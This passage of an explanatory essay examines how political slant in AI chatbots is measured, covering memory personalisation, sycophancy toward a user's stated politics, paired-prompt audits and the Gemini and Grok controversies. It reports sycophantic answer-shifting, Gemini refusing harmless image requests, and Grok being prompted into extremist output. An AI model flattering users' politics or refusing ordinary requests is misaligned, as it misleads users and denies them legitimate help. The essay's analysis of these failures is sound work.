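The researchers asked twice in each setting because ChatGPT's answers vary even when nothing about the user changes. To isolate the effect of memory, they measured the difference between answers with and without memory, then subtracted the difference between two answers in the same setting. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That is about a tenth of a point on the judges' seven-point scale, which few users would notice.

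Individual answers could move much further. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy asked whom to vote for in the Senate race. The answer was rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on it was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A screenshot of that answer would be genuine and would prove that ChatGPT can endorse a candidate, but only 2 of 576 voting-advice answers did so, both with memory on.

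The team's other example was a Republican in Ohio whose main concern was the price of medicines. Without memory, ChatGPT's voting advice favoured the Democratic side, scoring −1.5. With memory, it scored a neutral 0. If that user posted the personalised answer as proof that ChatGPT is fair, someone with a new account could ask the same question, get a left-slanted answer and accuse the user of covering for the company, even though both would be reporting what they saw. The researchers chose these two examples to illustrate their finding, and a reader who saw only them would greatly overestimate the average effect.

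The Algorithms+Elections Project calls the results preliminary. The evidence that memory changes the slant of answers is stronger than the evidence that it moves them towards the user's party. The differences seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, with no substantial change in tone or sources. However, Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, quotes the team's finding that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often. Researchers at MIT are studying the same problem. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they thought it too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias but warned voters against treating AI as a neutral source.

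A direct statement of the user's politics can change an answer far more than ChatGPT's memory usually did. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 500 multiple-choice survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ sharply. The models, tested in April 2026, included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since overtaken. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70–77% of the questions. The researchers then added one sentence before each question: "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The share fell to 14–43%, so every model answered more like a Republican than a Democrat.

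The matching sentence for "a progressive Democrat" raised the share only to 85–93%. The study's main measure was the distance between the models' answers and those of each party's supporters, and on that measure the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. This may be partly because a model that already answers like a Democrat has little room to move further left.

Törnberg and Schimmel also suspect that the models treat an unidentified questioner as a left-leaning academic. When they asked the models to describe the likely questioner, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democratic option 75% of the time. But when the researchers introduced the questioner as an ordinary American or a retiree in a smaller test, the answers moved right less than a tenth as far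 as they did for the conservative Republican. If a mistaken guess about the questioner explained most of the left-leaning answers, correcting it should probably have moved them further.

The researchers acknowledge that the Republican sentence may also have worked partly as an instruction to answer the way a conservative would. Either way, a user can type one sentence about their politics, ask a question and crop that sentence out of the screenshot, which may then show the opposite of the answer most people would get.

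A smaller version of the same imbalance appeared in newer models working as agents, which can search the web and carry out tasks. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) gave six models a stored memory that identified the user as a Republican, and the first three sources they cited shifted to the right. The shift equaled replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers, and was statistically clear in only two of the models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A memory that identified the user as a Democrat moved the sources left by less than a third as much, and that shift was statistically clear in only one of the paper's two comparisons.

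Users can influence answers without naming a party. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes between users who state an opinion, which a model can echo, and users who give only an identity, from which the model has to infer an opinion by stereotype. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) told ChatGPT the opinions of two invented users on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without mentioning a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The user with Republican-sounding views got more answers that mentioned "economy" and "local", while the user with Democratic-sounding views got more that mentioned "democracy" and "global". The study was small and tested one older model, GPT-4o, but it shows how a conversation about guns could affect a later answer about something else.

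A user's choice of words can have a similar effect. Someone who writes "death tax" instead of "estate tax" gives a strong hint about their politics. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) replaced one politically loaded term with another while keeping the question the same. The change reversed which side the model supported in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and in 4.2% for closed ones. Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*, reports that the traits models associated with candidates also shifted over time, so an old screenshot may be a poor guide to what users would see today.

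### Paired prompts as a cheap check

Anyone who doubts a screenshot can test it with *paired prompts*, two requests identical except for the political side or person named. A chatbot that refuses to write a speech for a Republican tax plan may be treating Republicans differently, or it may refuse to write political speeches for anyone. Asking for the same speech for a Democratic plan distinguishes between the two. The 2023 poems about Trump and Biden were persuasive largely because they came as a pair.

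A careful test takes about half an hour. The tester turns off memory, opens a new conversation for each request, and decides in advance what will count as a difference, such as a refusal or an answer half as long. The tester then runs each of the two requests ten times to see whether the difference persists, and should publish all 20 answers, including the unremarkable ones.

Companies use the same method on a larger scale. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. A grading model checks whether both requests in a pair get equally helpful and detailed answers, whether the answers acknowledge opposing views, and whether the system refuses either request. A system that gave one side three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points would get a low score.

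Pairs are hard to write and judge. Two politicians have different records, so a fair answer about one may be longer or harsher than a fair answer about the other. A request to argue that vaccines cause autism differs by only a negation from a request to argue that they don't, but the evidence does not support both claims equally. Graders also disagree. Two AI graders, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, agreed on whether a pair was even-handed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed because one answer merely observed that the issue was complex. Two honest people could disagree about a viral pair in the same way.

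Comparing a conservative request with a matching liberal one controls for a chatbot's general habits, but people still choose which pairs to post. Suppose a chatbot with no leaning refuses 5% of political requests at random. The chance that it refuses the conservative request in a pair and grants the liberal one is 0.05 × 0.95, or 4.75%. Someone who tries 20 different pairs has a 62% chance of getting that result at least once. If they post only that pair, it will look like a controlled experiment because readers won't see the other 19.

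Repeating the pair mostly solves this problem. If the refusals are random, the chance that the same pair gives the same result in three new tests is about one in 9,300. But a chatbot can have a fixed quirk on one subject, perhaps because of a badly written rule, and quirks in the opposite direction on others. Repeating the pair a hundred times would then confirm the quirk without showing a political leaning. To find a leaning, testers have to vary the subjects, as the large audits do.

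A model that scores very well for even-handedness can still give enough uneven answers to cause a scandal. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model scored 98.3% for even-handedness on the 1,350 pairs without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. If the score is read as the share of pairs handled evenly, the newer model handled about 23 pairs unevenly and the older one about 69. Critics could post all 23 as genuine examples of uneven treatment, even though the model treated the two sides alike in nearly every case.

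### When examples are strong evidence

Critics of AI companies can fairly object that this reasoning makes it too easy to dismiss any screenshot as luck. If the user asked a plain question, gave no hint of their politics and did not force a choice, the prompt does little to explain the answer. If strangers then get the same result on their first tries, the screenshot is unlikely to show a rare answer picked from many attempts.

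A few fresh tries can show a lot about how a chatbot answers a single question. Suppose a reporter announces in advance that ten colleagues will each ask the question once, and all ten get the one-sided answer. If the chatbot gave that answer less than 74% of the time, all ten would get it in fewer than one such test in 20. The reporter can then reasonably write that the chatbot usually answers this question that way. Announcing the test in advance keeps failed tries from going unreported.

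Failing to reproduce a chatbot's answer is weaker evidence than people often assume. If a chatbot gives a one-sided answer 14% of the time, about one in 20 testers who each ask 20 times will never see one. If it gives one only 1% of the time, a tester needs about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. Someone who defends the company by calling a screenshot fake after getting one balanced answer makes the same mistake as someone who judges the chatbot by the screenshot, because both rely on a single answer.

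Large numbers of examples can also overcome the problem of selection. In the first invented case, a million attempts would produce about 10 one-sided answers from the fair chatbot and about 10,000 from the leaning one. One screenshot can't distinguish the two chatbots, but 200 different ones could, since a fair chatbot would almost never give 200 one-sided answers in a million attempts. But the number of attempts is again unknown. If people had asked 20 million questions, the fair chatbot would be expected to give about 200 one-sided answers.

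The examples also have to be independent. The Alexa owners who repeated the questions about Harris and Trump provided good evidence that the difference was real, but all their recordings apparently came from the same gap in one list. A hundred recordings of that error are little better than one as evidence of how Alexa answers questions about taxes or abortion. Slanted answers on a hundred unrelated subjects would be much harder to attribute to an isolated error.

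The case is stronger still if the other side has looked for counterexamples and found few. Many partisans on both sides have the motive and the time to search. If left-wing users searched as hard as right-wing users for answers slanted against them and found almost none, that would be evidence that the chatbot leans left. But this inference requires knowing how hard each side searched.

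## Whether the systems lean when many answers are measured

A badly chosen screenshot can still correctly show which way a system leans. Checking this requires an *audit*, in which researchers ask the system a fixed set of questions and score every answer, including the ordinary ones. Most audits that use American questions find that most chatbots lean left. They disagree much more about how far, and about which company's models lean furthest.

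### What 10,007 readers saw

In May 2025, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford University released a study in which members of the public judged AI models' answers for political bias. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then showed the answers in pairs, without naming the models, to 10,007 Americans (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). For each pair, readers said which answer was more biased, or that both or neither were biased, and in which direction. The study collected 180,126 of these judgments.

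On 18 of the 30 questions, both Democratic and Republican readers saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw the slant as stronger and saw it in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw it in those of seven. The Democrats' judgment is stronger evidence, since they had no partisan reason to complain about answers that favoured their side. But the study measured perceived slant, and a Democrat who notices that an answer takes the Democratic side may also think the answer is correct.

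OpenAI's models had the strongest perceived slant, about four times that of Google's, which had the weakest. xAI, which Musk founded partly as an alternative to "woke" rivals, had the second strongest. The researchers could not distinguish the ratings for Google and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, from neutral. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* gives scores for individual models, with negative numbers for a slant towards Democrats. OpenAI's o3 averaged −0.17, and readers thought it slanted left on 27 topics and neither way on three. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged −0.02, and readers thought it slanted left on six topics, right on three and neither way on 21.

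The researchers also tried telling the models to be neutral. Readers saw less slant in the new answers and rated them as better. The instruction made the most difference to Republicans, who also became modestly more interested in using the models, according to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), a summary from Westwood's own group. The new answers contained more words like "complex" and "balance". On the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states remain divided. Hall warned in Harrison's article that some matters of fact or principle may have to outweigh what readers perceive.

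Newer models have since replaced all 24. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall described a second round on models released by late summer 2025. Gemini was the only major model without a noticeably left-leaning score, and Musk's Grok now scored furthest to the left.

Rankings like these have not held up well. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, January 2025) combined four methods, including political quizzes, and found that all 20 chat models leaned left. But it ranked Grok among the least biased and two Gemini models among the most biased, nearly the reverse of what Westwood's readers reported four months later. The two studies used different model versions and different methods, and either could explain the reversal. The result of an even older study, which had ChatGPT answer as an average Democrat and an average Republican, was more fragile. AI Snake Oil reported that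 when a critic reversed the order of the two parties in the prompt, the chatbot's "opinions" mostly matched the Republican ones.

### Answers that both sides approve of

In a more recent study, *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) first asked 7,434 Americans where they each stood on four of 20 disputed issues, such as abortion, gun control and school vouchers. Participants then read one answer on each of their four issues, without knowing which model wrote it, and rated their agreement with statements such as "I approve of this AI response". The researchers took their prompts from real Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. They converted the ratings to a scale from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement).

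The researchers also had GPT write three versions of each answer. Two argued for only one side, and the third gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging reasonable disagreement.

| Answer | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
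| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, told to argue the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, told to give both sides | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The deliberately liberal answers produced a gap of 0.28 between the two sides, compared with 0.12 for GPT's default answers and 0.06 for Claude's. By this measure, GPT's default answers divided readers a little over two-fifths as much as open advocacy for the liberal side did, and Claude's about a fifth as much.

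Something in the default answers, rather than a general distrust of AI, probably put conservatives off. The last row of the table shows that they approved of the two-sided answers almost exactly as much as liberals did.

The direction also varied by issue. On school vouchers, and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most of the models' default answers did better with the conservative side. Grok came close to a tie partly because its answers pleased liberals more on abortion and affirmative action, and conservatives more on deportation and taxing the wealthy. Neither side liked Grok's answers much. On 19 of the 20 issues, at least one of the other answers did better with one side without doing worse with the other.

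### The Washington Post test and its replication

In June 2026 The Washington Post put Westwood's questions to six newer models (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The newspaper connected to each model directly, without the consumer app, and asked for answers of no more than 30 words. A reporter marked each answer as containing a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. To check for chance variation, the Post asked every question five times and had an AI model label those answers. Its labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases.

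OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave a one-sided left answer 80% of the time and a one-sided right answer only once. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists left-only figures of 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as having "conservative principles", gave left-only answers 50% of the time. OpenAI told the Post that it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test did not reflect how most people use Claude, which normally has more room for context.

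A critic of the test tried to measure how much such objections mattered by repeating the experiment on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removing parts of the set-up one after another. The table shows the share of one-sided left answers at each stage.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80% | 43.3% |
| The critic's repeat with the same instructions | Similar | 38.0% |
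| Without the 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any system prompt | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The word limit had the largest effect on Claude. Thirty words is about two sentences, and a model that has to leave something out may leave out a whole side. But both sides can fit, since Gemini included them in 93% of its answers under the same limit. The Post's test therefore partly measured which argument a model keeps when it keeps only one, and users who set no limit will seldom see such one-sided answers.

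None of the other instructions mentioned politics. They told the model to write at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old, to avoid the first person, not to mention the prompt and to leave the essay untitled. Removing them cut GPT-5.5's figure by another 28 points. The critic expected the reading level to matter most, but in separate tests the sentence about the title seemed to matter more, perhaps because the word "essay" leads a model to argue a case. The difference was within the margin of error, so this is only a guess. If so, a firm that builds a chatbot into its own product could make the answers more one-sided just by asking for short essays.

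Unlike the earlier changes, the last one altered which answers counted rather than how the model behaved. The critic kept a question only if at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. This removed, for example, a question about whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory for resources. Most Republicans would also say no, so that answer hardly shows that a model sides with Democrats.

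Dropping that question is easy to defend, but the critic chose the 30% threshold after the Post had published its results, and a different threshold would give different percentages. The percentages imply that 19 of the 30 questions remained, each asked five times. GPT-5.5's 15.8% is therefore 15 of 95 answers, which could all come from three questions that it answered one-sidedly every time. Claude's zero comes from the same 19 questions and doesn't rule out one-sided answers to others.

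An answer can also mention both sides and still favour one, which the Post's method would miss. The critic therefore rescored the surviving answers by a stricter standard. Of GPT-5.5's answers, 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left, but only 21.1% failed to give right-leaning arguments real substance. Of Claude's, 29.5% showed a preference for the left, and all of those still treated the right's arguments seriously. When the critic scored each answer's overall position, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were left of centre, but only 10.5% of all its answers were solidly left. Of Claude's, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left.

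These stricter scores came from two AI judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, made by the same companies as the models under test. The judges checked each other's scores, and the critic read a sample by hand. But Westwood and colleagues found that models were poor at predicting which answers people would call slanted. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. If the two judges shared that tendency, the stricter scores would exaggerate the lean.

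### A moderate average can hide strong views

All these figures average over topics, so they can hide strong leanings on individual topics. Suppose a researcher scores each conservative answer as +1 and each liberal one as −1. A model that gives five of each gets an average of zero, even if it sounds like a committed Democrat on health care and a committed Republican on guns.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, found this pattern in many of the 31 models they tested. In one task, they told each model to pretend to be a US voter and answer 46 questions from a national survey of 60,000 people. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on health care, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on gun control and policing. Llama's most conservative answers were on abortion, DeepSeek's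 on government spending and Grok's on climate. OpenAI's GPT-4o was the closest to a consistent partisan, with answers close to those of strong Democrats on nearly every topic.

The researchers also used the variance of each model's answers to measure inconsistency, and found most models about as inconsistent as ordinary voters. But if every answer scores either +1 or −1, the variance is always 1 − m², where m is the average score, so it adds no information to the average. It can't distinguish a model with mild views from one with strong views that cancel out. The scores for separate topics are better evidence, although they come from a handful of questions each and from models that were playing a role.

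A user who asked Mistral Nemo only about guns and the police could post a dozen real conservative answers and still be wrong about the model's overall political leaning.

### The dispute over what counts as neutral

Slant is measured against a baseline, and people disagree about which baseline to use. One candidate is the median voter, the person in the middle of public opinion. The Post compared answers with public opinion in this way when it noted that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek both argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. This baseline is easy to measure with polls and gives no special authority to experts or technology companies.

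However, the result depends on the group the models are compared with. Aldahoul and colleagues found that the same 31 models looked strikingly liberal compared with voters. Compared with members of Congress, they fell between the parties on ordinary partisan votes, but on civil rights and social justice the typical model was more liberal than 86% of congressional Democrats. Most of the models were moderate compared with Supreme Court justices.

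Results also depend on the country. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on a test before Sweden's election that year, in which six models wrote roughly 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues. Five usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics, while the sixth, Grok, stood out on migration, crime and gender. The political middle can also shift over time. The critic of the Post's test pointed out that many Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs with pride. A model that has given the same answer about tariffs throughout would now seem further left.

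Others would judge an answer by its balance of arguments, as the Post did. This suits questions such as the death penalty, where people who agree on the facts still disagree about what matters. It works badly when one side's case is weak or repugnant. Only Gemini, the most balanced model in the Post's test, offered an argument for military conquest, which was that it could strengthen the US economy. In 2024, a user asked an earlier Gemini model whether Musk's tweeting of memes or Hitler had harmed society more. The model declined to choose, and Google quickly fixed the problem.

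A definition in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) is meant to prevent this by requiring that significant viewpoints be represented "fairly and proportionally", without exaggerating fringe ones, but somebody has to decide which views are fringe. Even a careful two-sided answer will strike some people as slanted. One participant in the study by Stray and colleagues objected to a balanced answer on school vouchers because "There are not two sides of this coin".

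The third candidate for a baseline is expert evidence. A chatbot would report what the research supports, whichever party that favors. The Decoder raised this objection to the Post's test, arguing that right-leaning positions on some of its topics conflict with scientific consensus. A model that declines to invent a scientific case against vaccines isn't showing a preference for Democrats. But most political questions also involve values, as Hall told the Post. Economists can estimate how much a tariff raises the price of steel, but how much a steel town's survival is worth is a value judgment. People who believe experts lean left will also reject this baseline.

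The same answer can seem fair by one of the three baselines and slanted by another. Suppose a chatbot is asked about a new tariff and says only that most economists expect it to raise prices. The answer is fair by the standard of expert evidence, at least in what it covers. It is one-sided by the standard of balanced arguments, because it omits the case for protecting jobs or national security. Whether it leans relative to the median voter depends on current polls.

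Some researchers have given up on a single definition of neutrality. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) proposes approximations instead, such as covering a reasonable range of views or being open about an answer's viewpoint. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) uses editorial standards that its researchers wrote from interviews with senior experts. The standards set different rules for different kinds of request, and the highest grade available is "approximate neutrality". Stray and colleagues define the neutral answer as the one that gets the most approval while pleasing both sides equally. But readers can approve of a comfortable falsehood. The researchers hope that opposed readers will keep each other honest, which is still a hypothesis.

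The left lean persists despite disagreement about the baseline. Stray and colleagues chose questions about values, such as whether to tax carbon, over factual ones, such as whether the climate is changing. Four of the five default models still did better with liberals. Scientific evidence may explain part of the lean that other audits find, but it can't easily explain this result.

### Direction, size and differences between companies

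The newest results mostly show the same lean. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (November 2026) examined which arguments eight models included in open-ended answers, which they put first and which they developed at most length. By all three measures, every model fell on the left on economic questions and on the libertarian side on social ones, except that Grok 4 was marginally below the paper's baseline on one economic measure. This is stronger evidence than another political quiz would provide, because the models were not limited to fixed answers.

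The lean measured in that paper was modest. On economic questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 opened with the left's side 59.4% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 59.8%, compared with 50% for an even split. A user who read only a few answers would struggle to notice it.

The lean is larger on more divisive questions. When Törnberg and Schimmel put 1,540 survey questions to their six models, the answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57–63% of all the questions and on 75–82% of the 293 that divide the parties most. People looking for a viral example tend to ask about those divisive subjects, so even someone who posted every answer would overestimate the chatbot's lean on politics in general. The same models also moved sharply right when a user claimed to be a conservative Republican, so any single figure for the size of the lean is doubtful.

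Tests that force a choice produce the most dramatic numbers. In October 2026 the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races, and told them to name one candidate and not to hedge. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection has some merit, because ChatGPT almost never endorsed a candidate in Princeton's audit of real accounts. Convovo's test shows which party each model favours when it has to choose, but very little about how often it takes sides in ordinary use.

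OpenAI's models have shown the strongest left lean in several of the best-designed tests: Westwood's first round, the study by Stray and colleagues, and the Post's test and its replication. Google's models did best with Westwood's readers and in the Post's test, and Claude leaned less than GPT in both the approval study and the replication. The ranking is not stable, however. Readers saw DeepSeek as neutral in 2025, but it came second for one-sided left answers in 2026. Even within the November paper, the order of the eight models changed with the measure, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.81, where 1 would mean an identical order.

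Grok's leaning is the hardest to determine. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* describes the evidence as mixed, since some evaluations found that Grok leaned left, like most models, and another found that it was the only one of eight to lean right. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* found that chatbots had changed little as power shifted in Washington, except for Grok. Anyone who assumed from Musk's politics that Grok leaned right would have been wrong about the version that Westwood's readers rated in 2025, but right about how Grok 4.7 picked candidates in October 2026.

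## Whether an example shows what the company intended

If the audits are right that most chatbots lean left, a left-slanted answer that someone posts is typical, but it still doesn't show why the chatbot gave it. Evidence of what the company intended usually has to come from other sources.

### Six causes and how to tell them apart

| Cause | How it produces slant | Evidence that would reveal it |
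|---|---|---|
| Deliberate instruction | Someone tells the model to favour one side, in the system prompt or in post-training | The instruction itself, or answers that change when testers remove it |
| Side effect of another rule | A rule about privacy, offence or style affects political answers that nobody had in mind | The same odd behaviour in cases that have nothing to do with politics |
| Human raters | The people who grade answers in post-training reward the ones that sound right to them | Different grades for the same answers from people with different politics |
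| Training data | The model repeats opinions that are common in the text it learned from | The same slant in the model before post-training |
| Deference to experts | The model repeats the view of scientists, economists or official bodies | Equal deference when the experts' view suits the other side |
| Chance | The software happens to draw an unusual answer | Other answers when people repeat the question |

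It is easy to test whether a chatbot is deferring to experts. Most economists criticise tariffs, which Trump favours, and most also criticise rent control, which many progressives favour. A chatbot that reports both views with equal confidence is following the economists. If it cites them against tariffs but is vague about rent control, deference can't fully explain its answers.

Musk and some of his critics nearly agree about training data. Brookings finds the left lean of mainstream chatbots unsurprising because so much of their training text comes from Reddit, whose users lean left, and from Wikipedia. In a July 2025 post reproduced by Maginative, Musk wrote that the internet holds a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a "much smaller mountain" of right-wing nonsense. If they are right, a company could end up with a left-leaning model by doing nothing, and would have to intervene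 to get a neutral one. Engineers can check this by questioning the model before post-training. Outsiders can rarely check the best-known chatbots this way because the companies release only the finished versions.

Causes can also combine. A model may pick up a mild lean from its training data, and raters who share that lean may then strengthen it without noticing. A company may also learn of a lean it never planned and decide to leave it alone. The lean is then no longer entirely accidental, though the company may have honest reasons for keeping it, such as a fear that correcting it would make the answers less accurate.

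### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google's Gemini app began generating images of people. Within three weeks, users had posted many of its mistakes on social media, including Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, according to Gizmodo (2024). Brookings also lists US Founding Fathers and senators from the 1800s. The app also seemed to refuse requests to depict white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* described the images as "often downplaying or even ignoring White people". Google turned off the generation of images of people on 22 February and published an explanation the next day.

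Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google Search, explained what happened in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024). He wrote that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become much more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Raghavan wrote that a user who asked for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should have received exactly that.

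Google therefore admitted to a deliberate policy and denied wanting its results. Both parts are believable. The policy was a value judgment, as the critics said, since Google could have chosen another default, such as matching the population of the user's country. But a company that wants to promote diversity has nothing to gain from images of Black Nazis, which offend nearly everyone, including the people the policy was meant to serve. The admission deserves more weight than the denial because it helped Google's critics.

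The refusals are harder to explain. General overcaution should have blocked requests for pictures of people of any race, yet users reported that Gemini drew other groups and refused to draw white people. Raghavan's post doesn't address that difference. The model may have learned to associate requests that specify white people with racist material, as a side effect of a rule against offensive content. That would still be a slant, and a user who ran into it was right to object.

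When the Trump administration cited these images in a 2025 executive order, it described a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements at the cost of accuracy", as quoted in Gizmodo's *Can ‘MechaHitler’ Pass Trump’s Anti-Woke AI Test?* (DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion). That description is roughly fair about the goal, but it suggests that Google knowingly accepted the errors to achieve it. Google's instructions to its engineers and its test results from before the launch could show whether it did.

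### Grok in May 2025

Musk's company xAI lets people on X tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On 14 May 2025, many of those replies began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk had repeatedly promoted. One user asked about a picture of a dog and received a long answer about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that got a similar reply when it asked about a player's statistics.

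In this case, the outputs alone were good evidence that someone had given the chatbot an instruction. Training data might lead a chatbot to endorse a conspiracy theory, but it wouldn't make the chatbot bring up that theory with baseball fans for a few hours on one Wednesday. The next day, xAI confirmed that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 on Wednesday morning, in a way that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic".

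Somebody intended the slant, but it isn't clear that the company did. xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" and did not name the person responsible. *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that, according to xAI, the change had bypassed its review process. Musk's own posts about South Africa gave critics a reason to suspect that the company's leadership had ordered the change, but an employee who hoped to please Musk might have written the same line without being told to.

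xAI had offered a similar explanation three months earlier. In February, users who asked Grok to show its reasoning found an instruction to ignore any source stating that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "thought it would help", and said that Musk was not involved, according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. One rogue employee is easy to believe in. Two in three months suggest that xAI's staff could change Grok's politics without much trouble, and that at least one of them expected the company to approve.

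Grok also cast doubt that week on the number of Jews killed in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this may have been a further accident, if the new instructions told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" and it applied them to another subject. But the text of those instructions came from Grok's own reply to a user. A chatbot asked about its instructions may repeat them accurately, as Grok did in February, or produce something that only sounds plausible. Its account of its makers' motives also needs to be checked.

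### Grok in July 2025

The cause of the July scandal is less certain, because xAI changed Grok's instructions twice in about 31 hours. On the evening of Sunday 6 July, it added lines to Grok's published system prompt, including one that encouraged "politically incorrect" claims. xAI says that late on 7 July, an update to other code mistakenly restored a set of old instructions. On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and wrote that people with surnames like "Steinberg" keep turning up in "extreme leftist activism". xAI disabled Grok's replies that evening.

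xAI then ran the kind of experiment that can identify a cause. It removed lines from the old instructions to see which ones mattered, and blamed three, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reprints. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The other two were about style: match the tone of the post, and reply like a human in an engaging way. xAI concluded that together they had led Grok to echo whatever extremist views were already in a conversation. By this account, a line with obvious political content combined with two that had none.

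This explanation suited xAI because it put the blame on old code rather than on the lines xAI had published two days earlier. Yet xAI removed the published "politically incorrect" line on the same Tuesday, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), so outsiders can't separate the effects of the two changes. Musk also attributed the replies to Grok being "too compliant to user prompts". Some users had certainly prompted it in that direction, including one who asked which historical figure would best "deal with this problem". But Engadget reports that other replies contained Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

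Nothing in this evidence suggests that Musk wanted Grok to praise Hitler. There is much stronger evidence that he wanted to change its politics, because he repeatedly said so in public. In June 2025 he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it told a user that right-wing violence tended to be deadlier, and promised a fix. Later that month he asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train it on. In July, Grok named "misinformation and disinformation" as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk replied, "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." According to Brookings, the next day's version named low birth rates instead. Both answers are opinions, so Musk can't have been correcting a factual error. A company's fixes can reveal more about its aims than the original answer does, because they show what its leaders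 consider a fault.

The New York Times put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*. By 11 July, the answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right. A version for businesses, which runs without those prompts, gave more neutral answers, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This suggests that the prompts caused the shift. The difference between versions may also help explain why audits of Grok disagree, since a researcher who connects to the model directly may miss the instructions that X users get.

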